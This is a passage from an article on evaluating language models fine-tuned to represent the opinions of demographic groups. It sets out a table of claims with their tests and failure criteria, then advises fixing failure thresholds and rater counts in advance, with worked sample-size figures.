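| It works for unfamiliar groups | Leave out whole groups, one at a time | Another group's real answers are a closer match |
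| It keeps up with changing opinion | A survey newer than all its training data | Repeating the previous survey is as accurate |
| Fine-tuning was worth the effort | The best prompt, with the same information | The prompted model does as well |
| It reflects real differences | Questions on which the groups agree | It invents a difference |
| It is still capable and safe | Ability, writing and safety tests, with and without personas | Any score falls by more than a limit set in advance |
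| Group members prefer its answers | Blind ratings by members, adjusted for length and checked for flattery | They prefer the untuned or prompted model, or have no preference |

Before seeing any scores, a developer should write down, with numbers, what results would show that the tuning failed. Otherwise she can always find one metric that improved, such as the 99.60% for MVPBench. She should also decide in advance how many raters to use. If members of a group prefer the tuned model 60% of the time, about 100 of them, each judging one pair of answers, are enough to distinguish that from a tie. If they prefer it 55% of the time, she needs about 385. She can't make up the difference by asking 100 people for four judgments each.
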